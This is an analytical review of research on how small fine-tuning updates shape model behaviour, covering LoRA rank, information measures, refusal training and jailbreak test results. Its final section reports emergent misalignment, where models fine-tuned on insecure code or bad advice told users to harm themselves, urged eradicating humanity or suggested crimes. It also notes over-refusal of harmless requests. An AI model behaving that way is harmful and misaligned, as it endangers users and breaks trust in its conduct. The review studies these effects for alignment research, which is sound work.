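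Thinking Machines found that rank-one adapters matched full fine-tuning when they trained models on mathematics by reinforcement learning. But rank-one adapters on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B have about three million trainable parameters in total, more than 200,000 times as many as the smallest TinyLoRA updates. In supervised training on instruction-following and reasoning datasets, low-rank adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning at first but then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. How small an update can be therefore depends on how much the model has to learn from the training data.

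The best-performing rank can also depend on the training algorithm. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, raising an adapter's rank past a threshold can make the model's performance collapse beyond recovery. The larger adapter can represent everything the smaller one can, so the task's requirements don't explain its failure. Similarly, when rank one gives the best result in an experiment, it may be because a tight restriction keeps training stable.

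### Refusals with low-rank adapters

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's refusal training is closer to the optimist's subject. Their three models had learned to reason by imitating the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and had become less safe as a result. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained them to imitate refusals, with five passes through the data for full fine-tuning and ten for the adapters. They saved a copy after each pass, and another language model judged each copy's answers to the 310 harmful queries. They compared the copies with the best combinations of safety and reasoning. They found that rank one was enough and that adapting just one of the three matrices in each of the blocks that transform the model's features also worked. On the coding tests, adapting one matrix did better than adapting all three.

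To explain the result, they analysed a simplified linear model. They proved that if a task requires a change with stable rank k, an update of rank r leaves at least a share 1 − r/k of the task unlearned. A rank-one update can therefore do well only if k is close to one. This supports their view that refusal training is low-rank, in the sense that most of the required change moves outputs along one direction. But it doesn't limit how many separate conditions determine when the outputs should move.

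Low-rank adapters did not help in every setting. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman used them to teach refusals to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant without reasoning training, the adapters did not offer a good trade-off between safety and performance on tests of reading and common sense. They explain this by arguing that reasoning is spread over many directions and can tolerate a stray change in one of them, while following simple instructions depends on fewer. But this model was also five to nine times smaller than the others, so either its size or the type of skill tested could be responsible.

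Results from larger assistants make the explanation less likely. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) taught refusals to three instruction-following models with seven or eight billion parameters, and low-rank adapters worked well on all of them. The training data consisted of 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses, whereas Xue and Mirzasoleiman had left jailbreaks out of scope. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on WildJailbreak, a jailbreak test, and the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

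| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks (%) | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 40.05 | 70.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 67.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, low-rank adapter | 7.80 | 69.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 18.30 | 54.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 9.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, low-rank adapter | 0.45 | 53.49 |
| Mistral-7B before training | 56.70 | 56.81 |
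| Mistral-7B, full fine-tuning | 0.00 | 6.25 |
| Mistral-7B, low-rank adapter | 7.15 | 53.36 |

Mou and colleagues found that full fine-tuning stopped nearly every attack, but the resulting models also often refused harmless requests, and two of them failed most of the knowledge test. When they mixed ordinary instructions into the data to prevent this, the fully fine-tuned models became easier to attack than the ones with low-rank adapters, and between 15 and 29 per cent of jailbreaks succeeded against them. The low-rank adapters were therefore the better compromise, though on two of the three models they left a gap of seven or eight points that an attacker could use.

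The adapters did worse with another training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two responses. On Qwen2.5-7B, 29.4 per cent of jailbreaks still succeeded after DPO with an adapter, compared with 15.95 per cent after DPO on all parameters. Full fine-tuning with DPO left the model's general knowledge intact, although its mathematics got somewhat worse. The data covered the same attacks in both cases, so whether a low-rank update is enough for safety training depends on the method as well as the behaviour.

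Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, state that low-rank adapters consistently do worse than full fine-tuning at safety. Part of the evidence they cite is a paper by Xue and Mirzasoleiman, who found the opposite. Their own measurements show only small differences on test prompts that resemble the training data. With rank-16 adapters, 87.6 per cent of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model's responses were safe, compared with 89.2 per cent after full fine-tuning. The corresponding figures were 92.4 and 92.2 per cent for a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, and 92.0 and 92.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The adapters lagged more clearly on a separate set of harmful instructions, where the larger Gemma model's responses scored 1.54 with an adapter and 1.24 with full fine-tuning, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (worst).

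Wang and colleagues then trained adapters of the same rank from a better starting point, and the share of safe responses rose to between 96.8 and 99.6 per cent, well above full fine-tuning. So the low rank can't have been what limited the first adapters. But finding the better starting point took extra information, which they got by comparing the models' activations on safe and unsafe responses using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into more interpretable features.

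### Many directions, unevenly used

A low-rank update can teach refusals, but this doesn't show that ordinary alignment training produces a low-rank update. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weight matrices produced by low-rank adapters and by full fine-tuning. They differed in structure, so an adapter is not a compressed copy of the change that full fine-tuning would have made. The adapters introduced strong singular directions absent from the pretrained matrices, while full fine-tuning did not. Weakening these new directions restored much of the performance lost during fine-tuning, with little loss on the newly learned task.

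How small an ordinary fine-tuning update appears depends heavily on how it is measured. Some papers describe these updates as nearly full-rank, while others emphasise how concentrated they are. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, shows that both descriptions can be true of the same update.

Like the pretrained matrix in TinyLoRA, an update has singular directions, each with a singular value that gives its strength. The threshold count is the number of directions whose singular value is at least 1 per cent of the largest. Stable rank adds up the squares of all the singular values and divides the total by the square of the largest:

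stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²) / σ₁².

Suppose an update has 100 directions, one with strength 10 and the other 99 with strength 1. All of them pass the 1 per cent threshold, so the threshold count is 100, the maximum possible. The squared strengths add up to 100 + 99 = 199, and dividing by the largest square, 100, gives a stable rank of 1.99. The stable rank is this low because one direction is much stronger than the rest, even though the update uses all 100.

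Both numbers need to be compared with the stable rank of a matrix that has no structure. In an n by n matrix of independent random numbers of typical size one, the squares of the singular values add up to about n², and the largest singular value is about 2√n, whose square is 4n. The stable rank is therefore about n²/(4n), or n/4, which is 1,024 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman described the updates from full fine-tuning as "quite high" in rank because their stable rank was mostly between 40 and 100. That is high compared with one, but a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would have a stable rank ten to twenty-five times as high. The updates were therefore strongly concentrated, though not rank-one.

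Altaf fine-tuned all half a billion parameters of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. By the threshold count, the average update used 97 per cent of the available directions, nearly the same as the 99.6 per cent for random noise. Its stable rank was 0.097 of the maximum, against 0.436 for noise, so by that measure it was about 4.5 times more concentrated. (The figure for noise is above a quarter because many of the model's matrices aren't square.) The update's strongest direction held 4.2 per cent of its energy, or sum of squares, against 0.6 per cent for noise.

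Most of the energy was in a long tail of weaker directions. The update needed 54 per cent of all directions to account for 90 per cent of its energy, compared with 72 per cent for noise. The threshold count does not show this concentration because it treats a direction barely above the cutoff the same as the strongest one. The cutoff is also arbitrary. When it was 10 per cent of the largest singular value instead of 1 per cent, the update used 79 per cent of the available directions and noise used 96 per cent.

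Premise 1 is therefore false if it means that ordinary fine-tuning changes only a few directions. Training changes nearly all of them, some much more than others. An optimist could reply that only the strong changes produce the alignment, so their concentration in a few directions would still suggest that alignment is simple. Altaf's control experiments test whether this concentration is related to alignment.

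### The same shape from Wikipedia and scrambled text

Altaf trained copies of the same model on Wikipedia articles, on computer code and on Wikipedia articles with the words of each document shuffled. The number of training tokens (words or word fragments) and the optimiser settings were the same as for the instruction training. In a separate experiment, Altaf applied DPO to the instruction-trained model, using 10,000 pairs of responses. One run used the real preference labels. The other swapped the labels for a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference for the model to learn.

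| Training data | Threshold count | Stable rank | Energy in the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 0.973 | 0.097 | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.093 | 4.0% |
| Computer code | 0.975 | 0.094 | 3.8% |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.941 | 0.042 | 9.0% |
| Real preferences | 0.966 | 0.053 | 5.8% |
| Half-swapped preferences | 0.967 | 0.055 | 5.7% |
| Random noise | 0.996 | 0.436 | 0.6% |

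Both rank measures are fractions of the maximum. Instruction data, Wikipedia and code gave almost the same stable rank. On a second small model, SmolLM2-360M, the type of data mattered more, but instruction data still fell between Wikipedia and code.

The preference experiment is the most telling. After training on the real labels, the model favoured the better response in 65 per cent of about 190 new pairs, and in 74 per cent when Altaf repeated the run with another random seed and sample of data. After training on the half-swapped labels, it did so in 51 per cent, no better than chance. Yet the two updates had the same overall size and stable ranks of 0.053 and 0.055, so no one could tell from the rank measures alone which model had learned something about people's preferences.

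Updates without alignment content were no less concentrated, so concentration doesn't seem to be a sign of alignment. It doesn't seem to measure how much a model has learned either. Scrambled text, which offers little to learn beyond how often words occur, gave the most concentrated update of all, but half-swapped labels, which also offer less to learn, didn't give a more concentrated update than the real ones. Altaf tested whether the scrambled-text result arose because training mainly pushes the model towards common words, but the updates from instructions and code showed the same tendency. The general shape, a few strong directions and a long tail, appears to come from fine-tuning itself.

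The preferences may have affected which directions the update used. Altaf compared whole updates by their cosine similarity, which is one when two updates point the same way and zero when they are unrelated. The two runs on real preferences had a similarity of 0.084, while the first of them and the half-swapped run had a similarity of 0.040. The first figure may be higher because both models learned the same preferences, but overlapping training data makes it hard to be sure. The number of strong directions did not reflect this difference.

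Altaf ran the preference experiment on only one very small model, and its preference learning was modest. Larger models could behave differently. In thirteen pairs of published models with up to eight billion parameters, the updates had the same general shape and were between 1.6 and 27 times more concentrated than noise. These pairs include code and mathematics specialists as well as assistants, and the assistants don't stand out as a group.

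Updates can also be small in overall size. In seven pairs of a pretrained model and its published assistant version, the update was between 1 and 13 per cent as large as the weights. To test whether a change this small must have had few requirements to meet, Altaf added a random update to the pretrained version of Qwen3-0.6B, matched in size to the real one in each matrix. The model's score on GSM8K fell from 59.5 per cent to between 4 and 6 per cent. The real update produced a working assistant that scored 64.5 per cent. That required preserving much of what the model already did well, so the update's small size doesn't mean that it had few requirements to meet.

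Altaf's test also undermines another argument from weight measurements. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues argued that post-training is superficial because it hardly changes the effective rank of a model's weight matrices, which is another measure of how many directions a matrix uses. The random update that ruined the model's arithmetic in the test changed the effective rank by only 0.5 per cent.

### What the strongest direction carries

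One can also test the optimist's reply directly by deleting the weak directions. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, did this for models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on all their parameters. They kept only the strongest singular direction of each matrix's update, rescaled it to match the strength of the whole update, and added it to the original model. They report that this recovered more than 99 per cent of the gains in reasoning.

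The figure slightly overstates how much of the improvement survived, because it is the reduced model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's. If training raises a model's accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent and the reduced version scores 79.2, the reduced version has 99 per cent of the accuracy but 96 per cent of the gain. Even so, nearly all of the measured improvement survived with one direction per matrix. The pattern was specific to reinforcement learning, and reduced models needed many more directions to perform well after supervised fine-tuning or training on a stronger model's outputs. Most of the refusal experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so this result gives no reason to expect a single direction to account for the refusals of a fully fine-tuned model.

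Cai and colleagues tested reasoning, while Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) also looked at other abilities. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, they applied the same reduction to five models trained by reinforcement learning. Four of the models lost about four points on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, and two to four points on tests of general knowledge. Three of those four also got worse at following instructions. The fifth model's safety score rose from 45 to 66, which Ye and colleagues attribute to its also having had supervised training.

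They conclude that the weaker directions, which hold most of the update's energy, maintain the abilities that the strongest one doesn't. However, the strongest direction holds so little of the energy that they had to amplify it considerably before it had any effect, and the amplified direction may itself have done the damage. One model's results suggest this. Its safety score was 78.3 before reinforcement learning, 77.4 afterwards and 73.2 with only the amplified direction, so the reduced version scored lower than the model with no update.

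On either reading, the number of directions that seems to be enough depends on what one tests. Someone who looked only at the mathematics scores would have concluded that one direction per matrix was enough and missed the loss of safety. Testing only refusals could similarly miss a loss of honesty or judgement.

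## How much information the pretrained model already supplies

Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers and got about two-thirds of the improvement in mathematics that full training gave. A single number can hold a lot of information or very little, depending on how precisely it is written, so the update should be measured in bits rather than by counting each number as one thing to get right. Measuring in bits also lets one ask how much the pretrained model already supplied, which the rank of an update can't show.

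### One number can hold a whole dataset

Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, showed how to reproduce any dataset with a formula that has a single adjustable number. The simplest version works by joining digits together. Suppose the data consist of three values, which in binary are 101, 001 and 110. Written one after another behind a point, they form the single number

α = 0.101001110.

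The first three digits of α give the first value. Multiplying α by 8 moves every digit three places to the left. Discarding the digits in front of the point then leaves 0.001110, whose first three digits, 001, give the second value. Repeating both steps leaves 0.110, which gives the third value.

Boué then hid this shifting of digits inside a smooth formula,

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α),

where x is the position of the value one wants and τ is the number of binary digits per value. Depending on α, the formula draws animals, produces small colour pictures or plays a voice that says "Hello world".

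However, the single parameter α needs as many bits as the data it encodes. A thousand 8-bit values, for example, require an α with 8,000 bits, or about 2,400 decimal digits. The parameter also captures no pattern in the data. When Boué encoded 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index and used the formula to predict the following days, the results were random. Boué concluded that counting parameters is a doubtful way to measure a model's complexity, and that measures based on description length are better.

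The same trick would work for refusals. A single number with 310 binary digits could store a separate yes or no for each of the 310 harmful queries in StrongREJECT. So someone who reports that a model learned to refuse by changing one parameter says nothing about the number of constraints unless they also report that parameter's precision.

### What 208 bits can settle

Morris and colleagues stored each of their 13 numbers in 16 bits, for a total of 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Everything else in the model stayed fixed, so training could produce at most 2^208 different models, or about 4 × 10^62.

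This gives a limit on what the update can do. Take k yes-or-no questions on which the original model gives no hint, and suppose that somebody decides the right answers by tossing a coin for each. Any particular model then has a probability of 2^(−k) of getting all k answers right. The probability that at least one of the reachable models does so is at most

2^208 × 2^(−k) = 2^(208 − k).

With 218 questions, this is less than one in a thousand, and with 228 it is less than one in a million. An update of 208 bits can therefore settle at most about 208 independent yes-or-no questions for which the pretrained model gave both answers equal probability. Unlike the results about random subspaces, this limit doesn't depend on the shape of the solution set or on the training method.

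Premise 2 is correct if it counts bits instead of directions and limits only the number of open questions that the update settles. But most questions may not have been open, which is a problem for the optimist. Suppose that each of the 2^208 reachable models already has a 99 per cent chance of answering any given question correctly, independently of the others. The expected number of models that get all k answers right is 2^208 × 0.99^k, which stays above one until k reaches about 14,300. In general, a question that the model would get right with probability p uses up log₂(1/p) bits. That is one bit at even odds, about 0.0145 bits at 99 per cent, and zero if every reachable model gets the question right.

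The same 26 bytes could therefore be enough for 208 requirements, 14,000 or any larger number, depending on what the model did beforehand. If a model needs only 90 per cent of its answers right to pass, 208 bits can cover about 390 even-odds questions, because many more models pass.

Morris and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already fine-tuned as an assistant. The 208-bit update therefore built on that fine-tuning as well as on pretraining.

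### How much an adapter holds in practice

A trained parameter stored in 16 bits usually carries much less than 16 bits of information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models from scratch on random sequences and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

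Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, did the same for low-rank adapters. Each of their sequences had 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2^11, a token takes 11 bits and a sequence takes 704. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can only memorise them. If the adapted model can be used to encode a sequence in 204 bits, the other 500 bits must be in the adapter. Tan and colleagues added sequences until the total number of bits stored stopped growing.

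On a small model, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, while full fine-tuning stored 3.95. Rank-one adapters on two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, stored between 2.0 and 2.5. These figures are lower bounds, because the amounts stored were still rising slowly when training ended.

Adapters with similar numbers of parameters stored different amounts of information depending on where in the model they were placed. On the smaller Qwen model, an adapter with 415,000 parameters in the blocks that transform the features at each word stored 2.27 bits per parameter. An adapter with 406,000 parameters in the attention layers, which carry information between words, stored 0.53 bits per parameter.

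A rank-one update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 entries. Its file takes up 131,072 bits, but at 2.0 to 2.5 bits per entry the update would hold only 16,000 to 20,000. That is still more than fifty times the amount needed to store a separate decision for each of the 310 StrongREJECT queries. A refusal adapter therefore has room for many independent requirements, whether or not training uses it.

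Tan and colleagues also attached adapters to a network with random weights. A rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the untrained network could not make any token much more likely than the rest. They then added one trainable parameter that scaled the network's outputs, and the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than the 2.96 it stored on a pretrained model with the same addition. So pretraining doesn't seem to let an adapter store more information. Small adapters do much more for a pretrained model because it needs much less additional information.

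### Measuring a task with and without the model

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned this idea into a definition. In their framework, a task T consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at a performance level δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on average:

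C(T_δ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches δ.

The conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest such program when it can also use the weights θ of a given model. The difference is the information that the model holds about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

To solve 90 per cent of school mathematics problems on its own, a program must include enough English to interpret the problems, some way to plan a solution, and arithmetic. A program that can run a language model may need only a short prompt to do the same.

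Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed these definitions to make sense of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models acquire nearly all their knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches them what format to answer in. The hypothesis's name is misleading for anyone interested in values. They write that models are "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned" so that readers don't confuse their subject with AI safety.

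No general method can find the shortest program for a task, so the researchers wrote actual programs and measured their length. Some programs put a few worked examples into the prompt. Others contained compressed training data and fine-tuned the model on it before using the model, and others contained a finished adapter. The researchers used the model to compress the text, so text that the model predicted well took few bits. The measured length included the Python script but not the standard software libraries it called.

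Some of the programs were very short. Before adaptation, the three pretrained models tested solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the GSM8K school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 per cent. The script takes up at least 2,832 of those bits, which leaves at most about 1,500 bits, or roughly 190 bytes, for mathematics. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a scale that compares translations with human ones.

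The last few points require much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4 per cent on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. The models' best scores in instruction following took slightly over 10^7 bits, or 1.25 megabytes. These scores come from IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys rules such as writing only in lower case or using no commas. For the pretrained Olmo3-7B, the best score took about 25 million bits on IFEval and 5 million in mathematics, although most people would find it easier to leave out commas than to solve word problems. The length of the program reflects what the model lacks, which can be quite different from how hard the task is.

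The same measurements on models that had gone through post-training, the developers' own fine-tuning, show this even more clearly. For these models, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect on the scores. The developers had already put much of the missing information into the models, though mathematics and instruction following were no simpler than before. Olmo3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens, and post-training for both model families included training data for these tests. Anyone who looked only at the last 10,000 bits would wrongly conclude that following instructions takes very little information.

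These results have serious limits for the argument about values. The program lengths are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not measure C(T_δ), because that would require finding the shortest program that does the task without a pretrained model. They therefore couldn't calculate the information in the models. They also didn't test anything like honesty or concern for others. Their work makes it very plausible that a few kilobytes can bring out complicated behaviour, but it gives no estimate of how complicated the behaviour is.

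### The same task needs a smaller update later in pretraining

If the number of trainable directions measured what a task requires, it should stay the same as long as the task does. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested something very close to this in 2020. They pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a copy every 10,000. They then measured how many directions each copy needed to reach 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning on six language tasks. These included judging whether a review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another.

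The number of directions needed fell steadily as pretraining went on, even though the model never saw the six tasks during pretraining. The questions, right answers and scoring were the same for every copy. If anything, the standard rose, because each copy was compared with its own fully fine-tuned version, and later copies generally did better.

The argument needs a count of the conditions in the task, which can't fall while the task stays the same. A defender of premise 2 could consistently say that the number of constraints did fall, because the count is relative to the models within reach. But that count measures what is left to correct, starting from a particular model.

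Aghajanyan and colleagues interpreted the number of directions as a description length for the task "within the framework" of the pretrained model. On this reading, the 207 numbers that adapted RoBERTa-Large to recognise paraphrases describe the task in under a kilobyte, but only to someone who already has RoBERTa-Large. The count did reflect the task's difficulty, since harder tasks needed more directions than easier ones throughout pretraining, but it was also lower for larger models. Morris and colleagues found the same effect of model size with TinyLoRA. Larger Qwen models reached 95 per cent of their best performance with fewer trained numbers, though school mathematics presumably has the same requirements whatever the size of the model.

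A model's pretraining data may matter as much as its size. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models' pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would help explain why those models needed only about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models.

*Bits That Count* (2026) draws the same distinction between eliciting a capability a model already has and teaching it a new one. Eliciting takes orders of magnitude less information. In many cases, a few bits from a single example are enough to reach a large part of the model's best performance.

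Reinforcement learning depends especially heavily on what the pretrained model already supplies. When the only feedback on a solution is whether it is right, each attempt supplies at most one bit, so Thinking Machines expected, before testing it, that such training would need very little capacity. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a small assistant on questions about made-up personnel records, including some secret codes that appeared only in the training answers. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 per cent of the information in the two-digit codes, while reinforcement learning stored none. For a code that occurred 64 times in the data, at most ten of the model's 1,536 guesses were right, so there was almost nothing to reward.

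If values work the same way, a tiny reinforcement learning update can make good conduct more frequent where the model already behaves well sometimes, but it would do little for a requirement the model almost never meets by chance. The success of such an update is therefore evidence about what the model learned in pretraining and earlier fine-tuning.

### Pointing to an elephant

The elephant objection from the forum debate applies the same point to concepts. Even if a model has a single direction for "elephant", nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one 16-bit number. The numbers that make up the direction represent an elephant only because the rest of the network already connects that direction with trunks, zoos and ivory.

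In terms of task complexity, the conditional description of "elephant" is much shorter than the unconditional one. If a model had a numbered list of a million concepts, choosing one would take about 20 bits, since 2^20 is slightly over a million. The number of bits would be the same for "triangle" as for "a just society", however much more complicated the second concept is. Choosing a neighbouring concept, such as "what most people would call a just society", would also take about 20 bits, so the shortness of a pointer doesn't show that it points to the right concept.

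The commenter who had inferred a simple morality from the single "evil" direction accepted that a direction doesn't contain the concept, but pointed out that the concept must still be somewhere in the weights, which are finite. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 gigabytes, and most of that presumably deals with things other than morality. So some decent approximation of goodness must fit into at most 8 gigabytes. The commenter suggested measuring what fraction of a model's weights deals with a given concept, which would estimate the concept's size much more directly than counting directions.

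Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove a formal version of this answer:

C(T_δ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ) + K(θ) + a constant.

Here K(θ) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the model's weights. The proof is that a program without access to the model can contain a copy of it, then do whatever the shorter program that uses the model did.

The bound is correct, but a tighter one is probably possible. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured, 8 billion parameters would hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. This is only an estimate, because they measured much smaller models and a better training method might store more. If a model of this size represents human values adequately, the bound still rules out the extreme pessimistic view that those values need a description too long for any computer to store.

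It doesn't show that values are simple, however. The model's 29 billion bits are about 140 million times the 208 bits in the 13-number mathematics update, and would leave room for billions of independent yes-or-no conditions. A description of values that took up a thousandth of the model would still contain 29 million bits. Many people who worry about the complexity of value could accept all of these figures.

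The bound also applies only to the standard that the model meets. A "decent approximation" of goodness may leave out the rare or subtle condition that the older worry was about. Complexity never falls as the standard rises and may increase, so the size of a model that meets a lower standard puts no upper limit on the complexity of meeting a higher one.

Human values could have a short description and still be hard to train into a model, because the definition of C(T_δ) ignores how long the program takes to run and how hard it is to find. Another participant in the debate pointed out that with unlimited computing power, a few bits might be enough to work out human values, since simple physical laws produced both people and everything they learned from. But nobody can train a model that way. The optimist needs a description that training can find, and so far the main evidence that training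 finds one comes from models trained on trillions of words written by people.

### Who checks what pretraining supplied

A small update therefore limits only the information that fine-tuning added. Most of the information in the values that the finished model acts on may have come from pretraining. An optimist like beren can accept this and say that the source of the information doesn't matter, as long as it is there. But then the case for optimism depends on whether what pretraining supplied is good, and we can't judge that from the size of the update.

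Some evidence suggests that pretrained models vary a great deal in how much information they already supply about aligned values. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on the same text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. The test described situations such as designing one's own successor, and offered one aligned and one misaligned action for each. Before any fine-tuning, the first model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time and the second 9 per cent. On questions from a source that the synthetic documents hadn't covered, the figures were 40 and 6 per cent.

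They then gave the models identical post-training, with about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the second 9 per cent. Because the post-training was the same, the difference came from what the models had learned earlier.

The experiment used multiple-choice questions and fairly small models, and choosing the right answer isn't the same as acting well. One result also makes the effects of pretraining harder to predict. After post-training, a third model, which had been pretrained on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly, chose the misaligned action less often than the model pretrained only on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training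 to target. If so, a developer couldn't judge what a model has learned just by checking its pretraining data for examples of bad behaviour.

It isn't feasible for people to check all the pretraining data by reading it. The part of the program that taught Olmo3-32B to do school mathematics had at most 1,500 bits, which a person could look through in a minute. The first stage of pretraining for the smaller Olmo3-7B used 5.93 trillion tokens, which would take about 45,000 years to read nonstop at 250 tokens a minute. Developers can filter such data automatically, as Tice and colleagues did for some of their models, but a filter catches only what somebody thought to look for. Developers therefore mostly have to judge what pretraining supplied by testing how the finished model behaves.

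## How one small update changes many behaviours

When developers test a model after fine-tuning, they often find changes in behaviours that the training data didn't cover. This could support premise 2, because if a hundred behaviours always changed together in the right way, a developer would have only one thing to get right. Simple algebra shows what a small update can and can't do to many behaviours at once, but how closely real behaviours change together has to be measured.

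### Three behaviours and one trainable number

Suppose a developer scores a model on N behaviours, such as how often it refuses each of N kinds of request. If the parameters change only slightly, each score changes roughly in proportion. Let J be a table with one row for each behaviour and one column for each parameter, where each entry gives the change in that behaviour's score per unit change in that parameter. As in Li and colleagues' experiments, let training adjust d numbers, z, which move the parameters along d fixed directions, P. The parameters then change by Pz, and

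change in behaviour ≈ JPz.

Each column of JP shows how all N behaviours respond to one trainable number. As with the ten sums, if the number of trainable numbers, d, is smaller than N, training can produce only some of the combinations of changes one might want.

Suppose a model has a single trainable number, and each one-unit increase in it raises the refusal rate by 20 percentage points for requests about bombs, 10 points for requests about poisons and 5 points for questions about mixing cleaning products. If the developer wants increases of 40, 20 and 10 points, raising the number by two units achieves all three. One number is enough because the needed increases are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, the same ratio in which the model already links these behaviours.

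Now suppose that most people who ask about cleaning products are worried parents, so refusals of their questions should fall by 10 points. No setting raises the first two rates and lowers the third. A setting of about 1.81 gives the smallest total squared error and raises the rates by 36, 18 and 9 points. The total squared error falls by 82 per cent, from 2,100 to 381, so a developer who looked only at the total would think training had gone well. But the error on cleaning products nearly doubles, from 10 points to 19.

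Many tests also set only a minimum. If the developer wants increases of at least 10, 15 and 5 points, setting the number to 1.5 gives increases of 30, 15 and 7.5 and passes all three tests, even though the required increases are not in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. StrongREJECT leaves this slack because it never penalises refusing too much. Adding harmless questions would remove much of it, because they need a correction with the opposite sign.

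When a model passes many tests after a small update, either the needed corrections were coupled or the tests were loose enough to pass without exact corrections. Corrections are coupled if the model already tended to change those behaviours together in about the right ratio. Either explanation is possible for any number of tests. Training chooses a low-rank adapter's directions, so the adapter may also happen to suit all the behaviours in the training data. The best evidence of coupling therefore comes from behaviours that were not in that data.

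### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, in which narrowly harmful training makes a model's answers harmful on unrelated subjects, is evidence that one small update can change many behaviours. Betley and colleagues published the original training data in 2025. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, describe it as 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no mention of the flaw. After fine-tuning on this data, OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as telling users to electrocute themselves or calling for the eradication of humanity.

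Betley and colleagues had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions they had selected, and 6 per cent on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

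This control suggests that the coupling comes from patterns in the pretraining text. In that text, someone who slips security flaws into other people's programs is probably more likely than average to be malicious in other ways, while someone who writes flawed code for a security class is not. Fine-tuning on the secretly flawed code may make all output typical of the first kind of author more likely. But training on the educational version doesn't always produce less misalignment. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5 and 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version.

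Training on data other than code can have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Each subject produced a similar degree of broad misalignment. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Reinforcement learning, which gives the model no bad examples to copy, also produced broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

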